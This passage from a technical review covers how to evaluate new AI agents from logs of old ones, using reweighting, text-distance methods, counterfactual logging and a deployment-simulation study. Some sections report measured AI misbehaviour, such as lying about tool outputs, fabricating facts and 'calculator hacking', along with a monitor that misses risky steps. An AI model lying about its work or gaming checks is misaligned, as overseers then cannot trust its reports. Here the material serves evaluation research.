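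Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this in a simulation where the weights were exactly right. For medium and large differences between policies, the reweighting error grew 20- to 50-fold, from about 0.02 to about 0.5 on their scale, as sequences lengthened from 25 to 400 tokens. The error from sampling the new policy directly stayed near 0.01.

Many of the differences that inflate the weights don't affect the outcome. One agent may explain a deletion in two sentences and another in three, but both delete the same folder. When the weights are computed from exact text probabilities, these count as different actions, so the log appears to contain less relevant evidence than it does. The remedies for language agents are meant to recover some of that evidence.

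### Reweighting against fresh responses

Landesberg and Narayan also tested reweighting on real language models. They took 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version that deliberately gave poor answers. GPT-5 scored every response, and they treated its scores as the truth.

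They compared 13 estimators in 16,250 runs, varying the number of prompts and the share of responses for which each estimator could use GPT-5's scores. For the other responses, the estimators used scores from a judge that cost about one-sixteenth as much, adjusted to match GPT-5's. The main measure was how often an estimator ranked two policies correctly, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

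| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Self-normalised reweighting | 38% |
| Reweighting with smoothed weights | 47% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78% |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights, adjusted for response length | 94.1% |
| Fresh responses, adjusted for response length | 94.4% |

The doubly robust estimator also uses fresh responses, so its good results are not evidence that the logs are useful. Adding logged responses with smoothed weights made almost no difference, and adding them with raw weights made the ranking much worse.

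The smoothing replaced each raw weight with a blend of curves that rise or fall with the judge's score, plus an optional constant weight of 1. This raised the effective sample size for the three policies that really differed from under 1% to between 82% and 95%. But nearly equal weights return roughly the old model's average score whichever new model is being evaluated, which makes the near-random rankings less surprising. The typical error of the smoothed estimates was about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, as low as for fresh responses. That figure excluded the deliberately poor policy, and the others were probably similar enough that the old model's score was a fair guess for all of them.

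Incorrect propensities were part of the problem. The identical copy should have had weights of exactly 1, but its effective sample size before smoothing was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to inconsistencies in how the hosting service recalculated the probability of an existing text. They could not separate this cause from poor overlap.

Fresh responses can also differ from those used to adjust the grader's scores. The cheap judge's adjusted scores were right on average for the copy, the larger model and the changed prompt, but they were 0.31 too high for the deliberately poor answers. The adjustment was based on the old model's responses, which included no answers of that kind. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking 50 to 200 trusted labels for each new policy. That many labels are enough to detect a large average error but too few to catch a grader that misses rare harms.

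The 94% refers to average quality in single replies to a prompt. Those replies could be judged without running any commands, but an agent's new output could not.

### A minimum error for reweighting

To explain why a high effective sample size is not enough, Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum for the standard error of weighted estimates. They pick a region $\mathcal{T}$ of requests and actions that matter to the new policy, and show that

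$$\text{standard error} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

In the original version of the coding example, where the successor asks and runs equally often, direct runs can serve as the region:

| Term | Meaning | Value for direct runs |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Share of the new agent's actions in the region | 0.5 |
| $\beta$ | Share of the old agent's actions in the region | 0.1 |
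| $n$ | Number of logged sessions | 100,000 |
| $\sigma_{\mathcal{T}}$ | Smallest spread of outcomes for any action in the region | 0.0995 |
| $\chi^2$ | How differently the two agents distribute their actions within the region | 0 |

A share $\beta$ of the log must represent a share $\alpha$ of the new agent's behaviour, so the average weight in the region is $\alpha/\beta$. If all the weights there are equal, the region adds $\beta(\alpha/\beta)^2 = \alpha^2/\beta$ to the average squared weight. Unequal weights increase this by a factor of $1+\chi^2$. Multiplying by the variance of the outcome, dividing by $n$ and taking the square root gives the formula.

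For the coding assistant, the minimum is 0.05 percentage points, which matches the standard error of the 0.55% estimate. If the old assistant had run only 1 command in 1,000 directly, the minimum would be 0.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. The minimum grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. The standard error a developer calculates from the log can fail to reflect this growth, because a log with no harmful direct runs contains only small weighted outcomes.

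For text, Landesberg and Narayan define the region by the per-token probability the new model assigns to a response. They set the cut-off so that 90% of the new model's responses fall inside the region, then measure how many of the old model's responses also do.

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | After smoothing | Old responses in the region ($\beta$) | Inflation of the standard error |
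|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 times |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 61 times |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 24 times |
| Deliberately poor answers | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 38 times |

They advise against relying on logs alone when $\beta$ is below 70%, and only the identical copy passed that threshold. But low coverage explains little of the inflation in the last column. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the factor $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only 1.3 for the changed prompt and 2.1 for the larger model. The rest of the inflation must come from the mismatch within the region, so a $\beta$ above 70% would not by itself make an estimate safe to use.

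### Coarser actions

One remedy is to ignore the wording and compare the agents' choices among a few categories. The coding example already does this with "asks first" and "runs directly". Two medical studies tried the approach with language models and obtained very different weights.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends a treatment every four hours for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It chooses among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The system's language model can output only valid dose levels, so its probability for each combination is known exactly. Pei and colleagues used the records of 500 hospital patients to estimate how the system would have done in place of the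 doctors.

Although there were only 25 possible actions, the effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500. One patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, and 47% of the ratios for individual decisions hit the cap of 20 or its inverse. Even a simpler model trained to imitate the doctors had an effective sample size of only 2.5, with hardly any ratios at the cap. Patients averaged nearly ten decisions each, and small differences from the doctors' estimated behaviour accumulated over them.

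The estimated benefit therefore depends mostly on a fitted model of outcomes. On a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1, with a slight discount for longer stays, the system scored 0.88 and the doctors 0.67. A second estimate also put the system ahead, but it used the same outcome model. Some comparison policies received impossible scores, such as −1.5 for choosing treatments at random.

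At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues limited the weights by mixing the system's recommendations with the doctors' estimated behaviour until no ratio exceeded 20. They also reduced the choice to five drug levels. The advantage over the doctors fell to 0.06, with an interval that included zero. This estimate is for the mixture, and the more the mixture follows the doctors, the less it reveals about the system itself. A developer could use the same method on a coding agent, but would then be evaluating an agent that usually behaves like its predecessor.

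In the other study, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) reduced each of the coach's replies to a choice of tool (none, web search, code or email) and a choice of style (concise or detailed). Seven students used the coach for 350 turns and rated 280 of them. At most 0.29% of the weights, or about one turn, reached the cap of 50.

Ozolcer and Bae's study differs from the sepsis study mainly in how many decisions each weight covers. They judged each turn separately, given the conversation so far, and do not claim to estimate the value of a whole conversation under another policy. They did not measure how an early change might redirect the rest of the conversation. They also ensured overlap by having the "always use a tool" policy choose tools in the proportions found in the log.

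Ozolcer and Bae's weights were manageable but may not have been accurate, because the log did not record propensities and they had to reconstruct them with a fitted model. That model's probabilities for tool choice were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Always using a tool scored higher than never using one on their combined measure (0.30 against 0.04), but lower on a measure that left out user ratings and the weights for health literacy. The average also obscured possible harm to users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, for whom always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. With seven people in four groups, that result could come from one or two users.

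With coarse categories, the estimate is also right only if an action from a given category is equally harmful, on average, whichever agent chose it. Suppose the developer files "discards changes, then runs" under "runs directly", since both skip the permission request. The successor then counts as running directly in 50.5% of sessions, and the weight for that category is 5.05. The estimate is 0.55%, still about half the true rate, but the average weight is now exactly 1, so the only warning sign of the error is gone.

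### Distances between texts

A more flexible approach is to use the log as evidence about actions similar to the recorded ones. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces probability ratios with distances between texts. The method starts with human-labelled responses from the old model and fresh, unlabelled responses from the new one. A separate program converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together.

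The method then weights the old responses so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. It measures closeness by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one collection of points onto another. Because the weights are free to vary, the exact solution gives each new response's share of the weight to the nearest old response. Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each share over several nearby old responses.

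The weights $w_i$ correct a cheap grader, whose scores are $\hat g$. With $N$ new responses $\tilde z_j$ and $n$ old responses $z_i$ with human labels $g_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big)$$

This has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with the grader's scores in place of the outcome model. If the grader is accurate, the estimate is good whatever the weights. If it is inaccurate, the weights can correct for its errors only if the old responses cover every part of the embedding space that the new ones occupy and the grader makes similar errors on similar texts.

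Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE by estimating how often people would prefer one model's responses to its rivals'. On Chatbot Arena data, the average error was 4.9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5, compared with 8.6 and 6.5 for the best alternatives using the same grader. The gain was less certain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on another dataset, where the error was 10.3 points against 12.5, with a standard deviation of 7.7 over ten runs. When they replaced the embeddings with simple word statistics, OTROPE won two of four comparisons, tied one and lost one. The competing reweighting methods used estimated ratios because the models' true probabilities were unavailable, so these tests do not compare OTROPE with reweighting by exact ratios.

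An error of 1 to 10 percentage points is acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but too large to distinguish harm rates of 0.54% and 1.04%. Adding labels reduces the error slowly, because part of it shrinks only as $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $n$ is the number of labels and $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which the embedded texts vary. If $d_0$ is 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labels.

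Agents also make both conditions harder to meet. Two deletion commands that differ by a single character can be close together in an embedding, even though one removes a temporary folder and the other erases a whole disk. Every new action has a nearest neighbour in the log, however far away, and the weights always add up to 1. In the coding example, the nearest neighbours of "discards changes, then runs" would probably be ordinary direct runs. If the grader rated the new action like a direct run, the method would not correct the rating, and the estimate would again be about 0.55%. Xiang and colleagues tested only single responses and left longer interactions to future work.

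OTROPE needs outputs from the new model as well as the log. Among 1,000 of those outputs, about ten would discard the user's changes, so a developer who read them could discover the new action. To estimate its harm rate, the developer would have to run it. If it destroyed wanted work in 50 of 100 trials in sealed copies of users' projects, its harm rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The range for the successor's overall harm rate would then narrow from 0.54–1.54% to about 0.94–1.14%, before allowing for sampling error in the log.

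## What to log so that a different agent can be judged later

Counterfactual logging means recording, when an agent makes a decision, whatever a developer will later need to estimate the results of a different decision. For example, to try a new agent's action in a sealed copy of a user's project, a developer needs the project as it stood when the original agent acted. A month later the files have changed, and nobody can recreate them unless the harness saved a copy. Probabilities, permission settings and the exact text the original agent read can also be lost.

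People use the term "counterfactual logging" for several practices. One is to record the propensity, which is the probability that the assistant would take the action it took. If a coding assistant had a 10% chance of running a command directly and did so, the log stores "10%" beside that action. Another is to record the options the assistant did not choose, including the tools it had available. If the assistant never changed a live database, the log then shows whether it could have. An engineer's blog post, tianpan.co's *Counterfactual Logging*, uses the term for storing everything the model saw, so that another model can answer the same request.

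A developer can also run a second agent in "shadow mode", which means giving it the same input as the live agent and logging the action it proposes without executing it. This can reveal a new behavior before release, such as discarding a user's changes, but not how much harm that behavior would cause.

To see the outcomes of alternatives, the developer has to make the agent sometimes try them at random. The simplest version of the coding assistant already does this by running a random 10% of risky commands without asking first, however dangerous they are. Those 10,000 runs caused harm 1% of the time, so running the other 90,000 commands without asking would have caused about 900 harms, compared with the 90 that occurred when the assistant asked. If asking changes the outcome only when a user refuses, the 2,000 refused commands would have caused the other 810 harms (with a standard error of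 about 90). Because of selective labels, the developer still can't tell which refused commands would have caused harm, but can estimate that about 40% of them would have. Getting this estimate harmed users, since the random runs caused 100 harms and asking first would have led to about 10.

### The Bing experiment

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a large experiment of this kind on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Ads compete for the prominent "mainline" positions on a results page. Each ad gets a score based on the advertiser's bid and the predicted chance of a click, and it can appear in the mainline only if its score reaches a minimum called the reserve. The team wanted to know how different reserves would have affected clicks and revenue.

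Ordinary logs gave confusing answers about how the top ad affected clicks on the second. In one sample, users clicked the second mainline ad on 7.5% of pages where the system expected the top ad to do well, and on 6.2% of the others. But when the team split the pages by how well the system expected the second ad itself to do, the pattern reversed in both groups: users clicked the second ad less often when the top ad was expected to do well. What people were searching for probably influenced both the predictions and the clicks. Other, unrecorded causes could have reversed the result again.

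The team therefore introduced a cause that it controlled. For each page, the system drew a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and multiplied all the mainline reserves by

$$m = e^{-\sigma^2/2 + \sigma\varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma = 0.3$$

The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% of them fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The draw did not depend on the user, the search or the time of day, so no hidden factor could explain a link between the multiplier and the clicks. The team collected 22 million pages over five weeks.

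To estimate the effect of raising all reserves by 20%, for example, one gives each page an importance weight, using the probability density of its multiplier under the actual distribution and under a proposed one centred on 1.2. Bottou and colleagues set every weight above a limit to zero, which drops those pages altogether, and then calculated how much the dropped pages could matter. Let $\bar Y$ be the expected value of the weighted outcome and $\bar W$ the expected weight, both after this step. If every outcome lies between 0 and $M$, the true value $Y^*$ satisfies

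$$\bar Y \;\le\; Y^* \;\le\; \bar Y + M(1 - \bar W)$$

Here $1 - \bar W$ is the share of the proposed system's behaviour that the experiment barely explored. The inner confidence interval runs between the two ends, widened to allow for error in estimating $\bar W$. The outer interval comes from the sampling error in $\bar Y$. The team needs to randomise differently if the inner interval is wide, and to collect more data of the same kind if the outer one is.

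The range of 0.54% to 1.54% for the coding assistant's successor that discards changes has the same form, with $M = 1$ and $\bar W = 0.99$. The inner interval corresponds to the range's width of one percentage point, and the outer interval corresponds to the sampling error at each end.

In the Bing results, the inner intervals widened sharply once the proposed reserves left the range the experiment had explored. Revenue estimates were noisier than click estimates because a few very competitive searches command high prices. To check the estimates, the team ran a second group of pages, or "bucket", of the same size over the same weeks with reserves about 18% lower. The measured results closely matched the estimates, but an 18% reduction is well inside the explored range, so the match is weak evidence for the accuracy of estimates near the edges. Compared with a control bucket without randomisation,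 the random multipliers slightly increased the number of mainline ads, but the differences in clicks and revenue were not significant.

Bottou and colleagues then used the same data to narrow the inner intervals and extend the range of reserves they could evaluate. Users see the ads but not the reserves, and many different multipliers lead to the same ads, so the team could weight each page by the probability of the ads it showed instead of the probability of the exact multiplier. A similar method would work for an agent whose permission threshold varies at random. A command that lists files passes at any reasonable threshold, so its session can keep a weight of 1.

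Bing drew a new multiplier for every page, so no user experienced higher reserves for long enough to change their habits. The estimates leave out such changes, as the team intended. Similarly, if a coding assistant decided at random whether to ask for approval before each command, the developer could measure the immediate effect of asking more often, but not whether users eventually stop reading the requests. To learn that, the developer would have to keep each user on one rule for weeks.

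### How logging goes wrong

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose news stories for the MSN home page, among other uses. It picked a story at random a third of the time. For each decision it logged the context, the action, the propensity (the probability of choosing that action) and, later, the reward, such as a click. A team can evaluate many policies from one such log, because the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

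The team built the service after seeing earlier projects log these four things incorrectly. To measure the effect of such errors, they took a day of MSN data, introduced an error into 80% of it and trained a policy on that part. They then compared the policy's estimated performance there with its performance on the untouched 20%. With correct data, the two agreed to within 5%.

| Error | How the team simulated it | Discrepancy |
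|---|---|---|
| The log records an editor's override beside the probability of the original choice | Overrode 10% of actions | 3.0 times |
| The chosen action slips in among the inputs | Added a marker for the chosen action | 8.7 times |
| Another program changes the inputs after the decision | Reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 times |
| Some inputs disappear | Removed users' demographic details | 2.4 times |
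| Some rewards arrive sooner than others | Moved up the clicks on two popular stories | 1.3 times |

A policy trained on a faulty log can learn to exploit the fault, so the errors might be smaller for an agent trained on something else. But the override problem also affects agents with permission checks. Suppose the coding assistant chooses to run a command and a filter replaces the command with a permission request. If the log stores "asked" beside the 10% probability of running, then evaluating a successor that asks half the time gives that session a weight of 5, while other sessions with a request get 0.56.

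If the developer counts only the harms visible by the end of the session, actions with slow consequences look safe. A broken build shows up within minutes, but a deleted backup may go unnoticed until somebody needs it. The Decision Service waited for the same fixed period after every action (ten minutes at MSN) before matching rewards to decisions. An agent developer could do the same but wait weeks.

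### Estimating without recorded propensities

If a log lacks propensities, the developer can estimate them from how often the agent took each action in similar situations. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (Narita, Yasui and Yata, 2019) proves that estimated propensities can give more precise results than the true ones. If the assistant had a 10% chance of running each command directly but happened to run 10.3% of them, dividing by 10.3% corrects for the chance difference. The method requires that every action had some chance of occurring in every situation and that the log includes whatever influenced the choice.

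A developer can feed the logged text back through the old language model and read off the probability of each token, a technique called teacher forcing. Landesberg and Narayan warn that the technique's reliability depends on how the provider built its interface. It also requires that the old model still be available. Storing the probabilities when the model first writes the text avoids both problems.

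Sometimes there is no single propensity to log. At Meta, auctions, caching and business rules all act on a ranking model's choices before a user sees an ad. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) work around this by running candidate models in shadow mode and training a classifier to predict which model chose a given ad for a given user. If the classifier estimates that a candidate is three times as likely as the old system to have made a choice, that choice gets a weight of three. They use these weights to train a model that predicts clicks and to correct its predictions.

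Malmir and colleagues tested this on five candidates whose true click rates they knew from a live experiment. The best version estimated click rates to within about 2% on average, but it picked the best candidate in only 22 of 50 subsamples, compared with the 10 expected from guessing. The candidates were nearly tied, and the top two swapped places in 24 subsamples. They concluded that these candidates needed a live test.

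The paper also gives a rule for when a log can be enough. A candidate's "cold-start mass" is the share of its choices that the old system rarely or never made. Even with unlimited data and accurate models, the candidate that looks best can be worse than the true best by up to twice the largest cold-start mass. For the coding assistant's successor, which takes new actions in 1% of sessions, that means up to two percentage points more harm. Guaranteeing a choice within 0.1 points of the best would require every candidate's cold-start mass to be at most 0.05%.

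Other methods don't use propensities. Xiang and colleagues use distances between texts, and Liu and colleagues treat the logging policy as unknown and train a model of the environment in which the new agent can act. Missing inputs are harder to replace than missing propensities, because a simulated environment trained on shortened tool replies will learn to produce shortened replies.

### What an agent's log should contain

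A tianpan.co blog post lists what a developer needs to run a new model on an old request. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) lists what an auditor needs to reconstruct an agent's decision. The table combines both lists and adds what is needed for reweighting and sealed tests.

| Item | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and prompt | The exact model version and the full prompt as the model received it | Someone edits the template, and the old prompt is lost |
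| Sampling settings | Every setting, including defaults | The same model behaves differently |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities actually used to pick each token | The developer has to recompute them, perhaps from a changed model |
| Tool outputs | The original reply and any shortened version the agent saw | The reason for a decision disappears |
| Permissions | The tools available, the rule in force and who granted access | An impossible action looks merely unlikely |
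| Human approvals | What the person saw and how they answered | A user's caution looks like the agent's |
| Blocked actions | The proposed action, its probability and what stopped it | A dangerous attempt looks like good behaviour |
| Environment | A copy of the files and other state | Nobody can test another action from the same point |

Temperature, a sampling setting, controls how much a model's choices vary. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its propensities are all 0 or 1. A log made this way has no overlap with an agent that chooses differently, however carefully the developer records it.

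An assistant can ask permission in thousands of wordings, so token probabilities also don't directly give the propensity of that action. A developer can estimate an action's propensity by having the agent write its next step 100 times from the same prefix, without running any of them. If 10 of the 100 would run the command, the propensity of running it is about 10%. If none would, the 95% upper bound is still about 3%, by the rule of three. This takes a lot of compute, so the developer might do it for only a random sample of decisions.

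### When the log summarises a tool's reply

The blog post describes a team that wanted to test a new model on last month's requests. The team's log held the old model's full answers but only a one-line summary of each tool's output, so the new model was answering different requests from those the old model had faced.

Such a log can also create hidden confounding, which happens when something missing from the log influenced both the agent's action and the outcome. Suppose the coding assistant lists a folder before deleting it, and the tool's output includes the line "no backup found". After reading this, the assistant usually asks the user. The log stores only "folder listed successfully", so a deletion with a backup looks the same as one without. The developer sees the assistant ask in one session and run the command in another, and concludes that the difference was random. The earlier log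 that did not mark 10,000 especially dangerous commands had this defect, and it gave a harm rate of 0.55% when the true rate was 1.41%.

Logging the probability of each action when it was taken would have fixed that estimate, even without the reason for those probabilities. But this works only because the successor runs half of all commands regardless of what the tool reports. If it also based its decisions on the line about backups, the developer would need the tool's original reply to work out what the successor would have done.

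Users can also introduce hidden confounding when a product lets them choose among several models. Developers may pick one coding assistant for difficult repositories and another for easy ones, so a comparison of success rates partly compares repositories. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with running each model on stored requests, is enough to recover each model's true value. The experiment shows how people judge a given output without the bias from their choice of model, and running the models on stored requests shows which outputs each one produces. The large log can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without it.

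The proof assumes that the stored request contains everything that affected the model, which is false if the log keeps only a summary of a tool's reply. The proof also covers only one round of output. Most agent sessions have several rounds, and a user's unrecorded knowledge and habits shape their later messages, which in turn affect what the model does next.

### Measuring whether the evidence is sufficient

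Solozobov's July 2026 paper tries to measure how much of a decision can be reconstructed from a trace. It defines eight properties that a safety claim may depend on, such as what the agent did, what it had permission to do and what a monitor was shown. Each property has a list of required evidence, and its score is the share of that list that the trace contains. Solozobov argues for reporting the lowest score among the properties that a claim depends on, because a complete list of tool calls can't make up for a missing permission record.

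The released software is simpler. It makes twelve checks, scores each as 1, 0.5 or 0, and takes the average.

| Trace | Score |
|---|---|
| Public session with a coding agent | 0.458 |
| Public web-research session with a grade | 0.458 |
| Log from Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute | 0.667 |
| Artificial trace written as a good example | 0.833 |

The two public sessions had the same score but were missing different information. The coding session had no record of any grader or monitor, and the web-research session had an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. None of the three real traces included the exact model version.

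Solozobov also reports that no trace met the conditions for running the decision again under altered circumstances. This is partly because the software never gives full marks on one of the relevant checks, but the real traces fell short on others too. The study used only four traces, relied on lists of evidence that one author drew up, and didn't try to rerun anything, so its scores don't show how good agent logs are in general. They do show that a trace can look complete and still lack what a particular claim depends on.

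A companion check tests whether a monitor scored each risky step. In one of its two artificial examples, the trace lists a monitor, but that monitor scored only one of three risky steps and missed a money transfer and the deletion of a record. A developer who logged only "monitor: on" would not notice the missing scores.

### Actions too dangerous to try

MSN could show a random story a third of the time because a dull story does little harm. Developers can't randomize an agent's most dangerous actions in the same way. An assistant would have to delete files without a backup about 300 times, with no loss of wanted data, to show with 95% confidence that such deletions lose wanted data less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, about 30 people would lose data in those 300 trials. Even at Bing, Bottou and colleagues considered some policies not worth exploring, such as those known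 to attract fraud.

A responsible developer keeps the probability of dangerous actions, which matter most for safety, as close to zero as possible. The amount of data needed to evaluate an action is inversely proportional to its probability, so even with better record-keeping, the log will contain the least information about these actions.

Randomising among safe options helps answer some questions. Suppose a filter gives each command a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.5. If the developer drew the threshold at random between 0.3 and 0.5, commands that score 0.4 would sometimes run and sometimes be blocked. The developer could then estimate how much harm a stricter filter prevents and how much work it interrupts. The log would still contain no outcomes for commands that score 0.6, so the developer could not use it to evaluate a looser filter.

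Logs from a cautious policy sometimes show what less cautious policies would have done, at no extra risk. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes for an unresponsive machine before moving its work elsewhere. Because the log showed when each machine recovered, Agarwal and colleagues could calculate what any shorter wait would have done, and they estimated that a better rule would reduce wasted time by 19%. Once the service adopted shorter waits, its log would no longer show which machines would have recovered later. Similarly, the log of an agent that holds every outgoing email for ten minutes would show how many mistakes users catch in the first two minutes, although people may check more slowly when they know they have ten. The log would not show how much damage the cancelled emails would have done.

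Developers can also run a blocked action in a sealed copy of the user's environment. This can show which files a command would have deleted, but not whether the user still wanted them. Some actions can't be usefully tested this way, such as sending a message whose harm depends on how a real customer reacts.

Where neither approach works, people can review a random sample of refused commands without running them. In the running example, they might read 200 of the 2,000 refused commands and judge that 80 would have caused harm, which is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 47%. These judgements are predictions, but here the developer can check them against the 40% calculated from the direct runs. The direct runs contain no examples of irrecoverable data loss, so an estimate for that harm would depend on the reviewers' judgement alone.

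### The cost in privacy

A log detailed enough to judge a different agent later contains far more personal information than a list of answers. It holds users' full messages, the documents the agent opened and the customer records its tools returned. According to a post on tianpan.co, such logs are about ten times larger than logs of outputs alone, though that figure is one practitioner's rule of thumb. The post recommends limiting who can rerun old requests, keeping full traces for about 30 days and replacing details such as email addresses with codes, using the same code each time a detail appears.

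Privacy protections can reintroduce hidden confounding. An agent may have asked before sending a file because the recipient was outside the company. If the log replaces the address with a random code, an evaluator can't see that reason. The developer could store the label "external" instead of the address, but would have to know in advance that the distinction will matter.

Keeping full traces for only some sessions also reduces the exposure. These sessions should be chosen at random, and the selection probability recorded, because a rule such as "drop anything over a certain length" removes the most complicated sessions. But when the kept traces show no failures, keeping only 1% of sessions makes the upper limit on the failure rate a hundred times higher than keeping them all.

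## Running a new agent on logged conversations and tasks

A developer who has kept full traces can also put the new agent in the old one's place. They take a logged prefix, let the new agent produce the next step and grade what it does. If $d_0(h)$ is the share of logged prefixes with history $h$, and $g(h,a)$ is the average harm after action $a$, this form of replay estimates

$$V_{\text{replay}} = \sum_h d_0(h) \sum_a \pi_1(a \mid h)\, g(h,a)$$

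The formula does not use the old agent's probabilities, so it needs no importance weights and the two agents' actions do not have to overlap. If the new agent discards users' changes in 1% of sessions, it will do so in about 1% of replayed sessions, where someone can see this action that reweighting would have left out.

The log still limits the estimate because it holds no outcomes for actions the old agent didn't take. A grader has to judge those actions from their text or from a simulated result. The prefixes also come from the old agent's sessions, and the new agent might never have reached the same situations.

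### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their replay of ChatGPT conversations deployment simulation. They pick conversation prefixes at random and have the candidate model respond in a setting as close as possible to the real product. An automated audit then searches the responses for previously untracked types of misbehaviour, which they add to their list. They settle on a grader prompt for each type and use the share of responses it flags as the forecast. After release, they repeat the audit and grading on real conversations and report how far off the forecast was.

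The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour concern vulnerable users or harmful content, such as hate, extremism and help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background.

The graders label only the last response, so every rate is per response. If each response carried the same independent risk, a failure that occurs in 35 of 100,000 responses would occur in about 0.7% of 20-response conversations.

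Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. The first uses the previous model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model. The second uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover only nine of the content categories.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Over three releases, the real rate in those nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the hard prompts correctly predicted 7.

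Extremism accounts for much of this gap. Every model's rate of unsafe answers to the hard prompts about extremism was 0%, so those prompts showed no change in any of the three releases. This is a real weakness of a fixed test, but three of the hard prompts' six errors come from this one topic. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing.

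The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, with much larger errors in a few categories. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation comes from some categories being far more common than others, which the last model's rates would show too. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

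| Category | Last model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. That forecast was 21 times too low, whereas a forecast of no change would have been 3.2 times too low.

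Overall, the simulation did no better than the assumption of no change. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the observed count $K$ in $N$ responses would be if the forecast $p$ were right:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

A few common categories dominate this average. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for nearly 90% of the remaining deficit. The comparison is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

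Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, which matter more. Its error was smaller than that of assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer learns which categories have changed only after the release, so when the simulation forecasts a large change beforehand, the developer still has to decide whether to believe it.

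### Changes to the preregistered forecasts

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

After looking, they found two mistakes, both of which favoured the simulation. A bug in their code had made the hard prompts' forecasts worse. They had also copied the old model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation scored better and the p-value, which is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better.

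| Forecasts | Against the last model's rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised after release, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The forecasts filed before release did not show a significant advantage over either method. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The score of 12 out of 13 is not a purely prospective test, because it combines GPT-5.4 with two earlier releases that the team analysed retrospectively.

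### Where the errors came from

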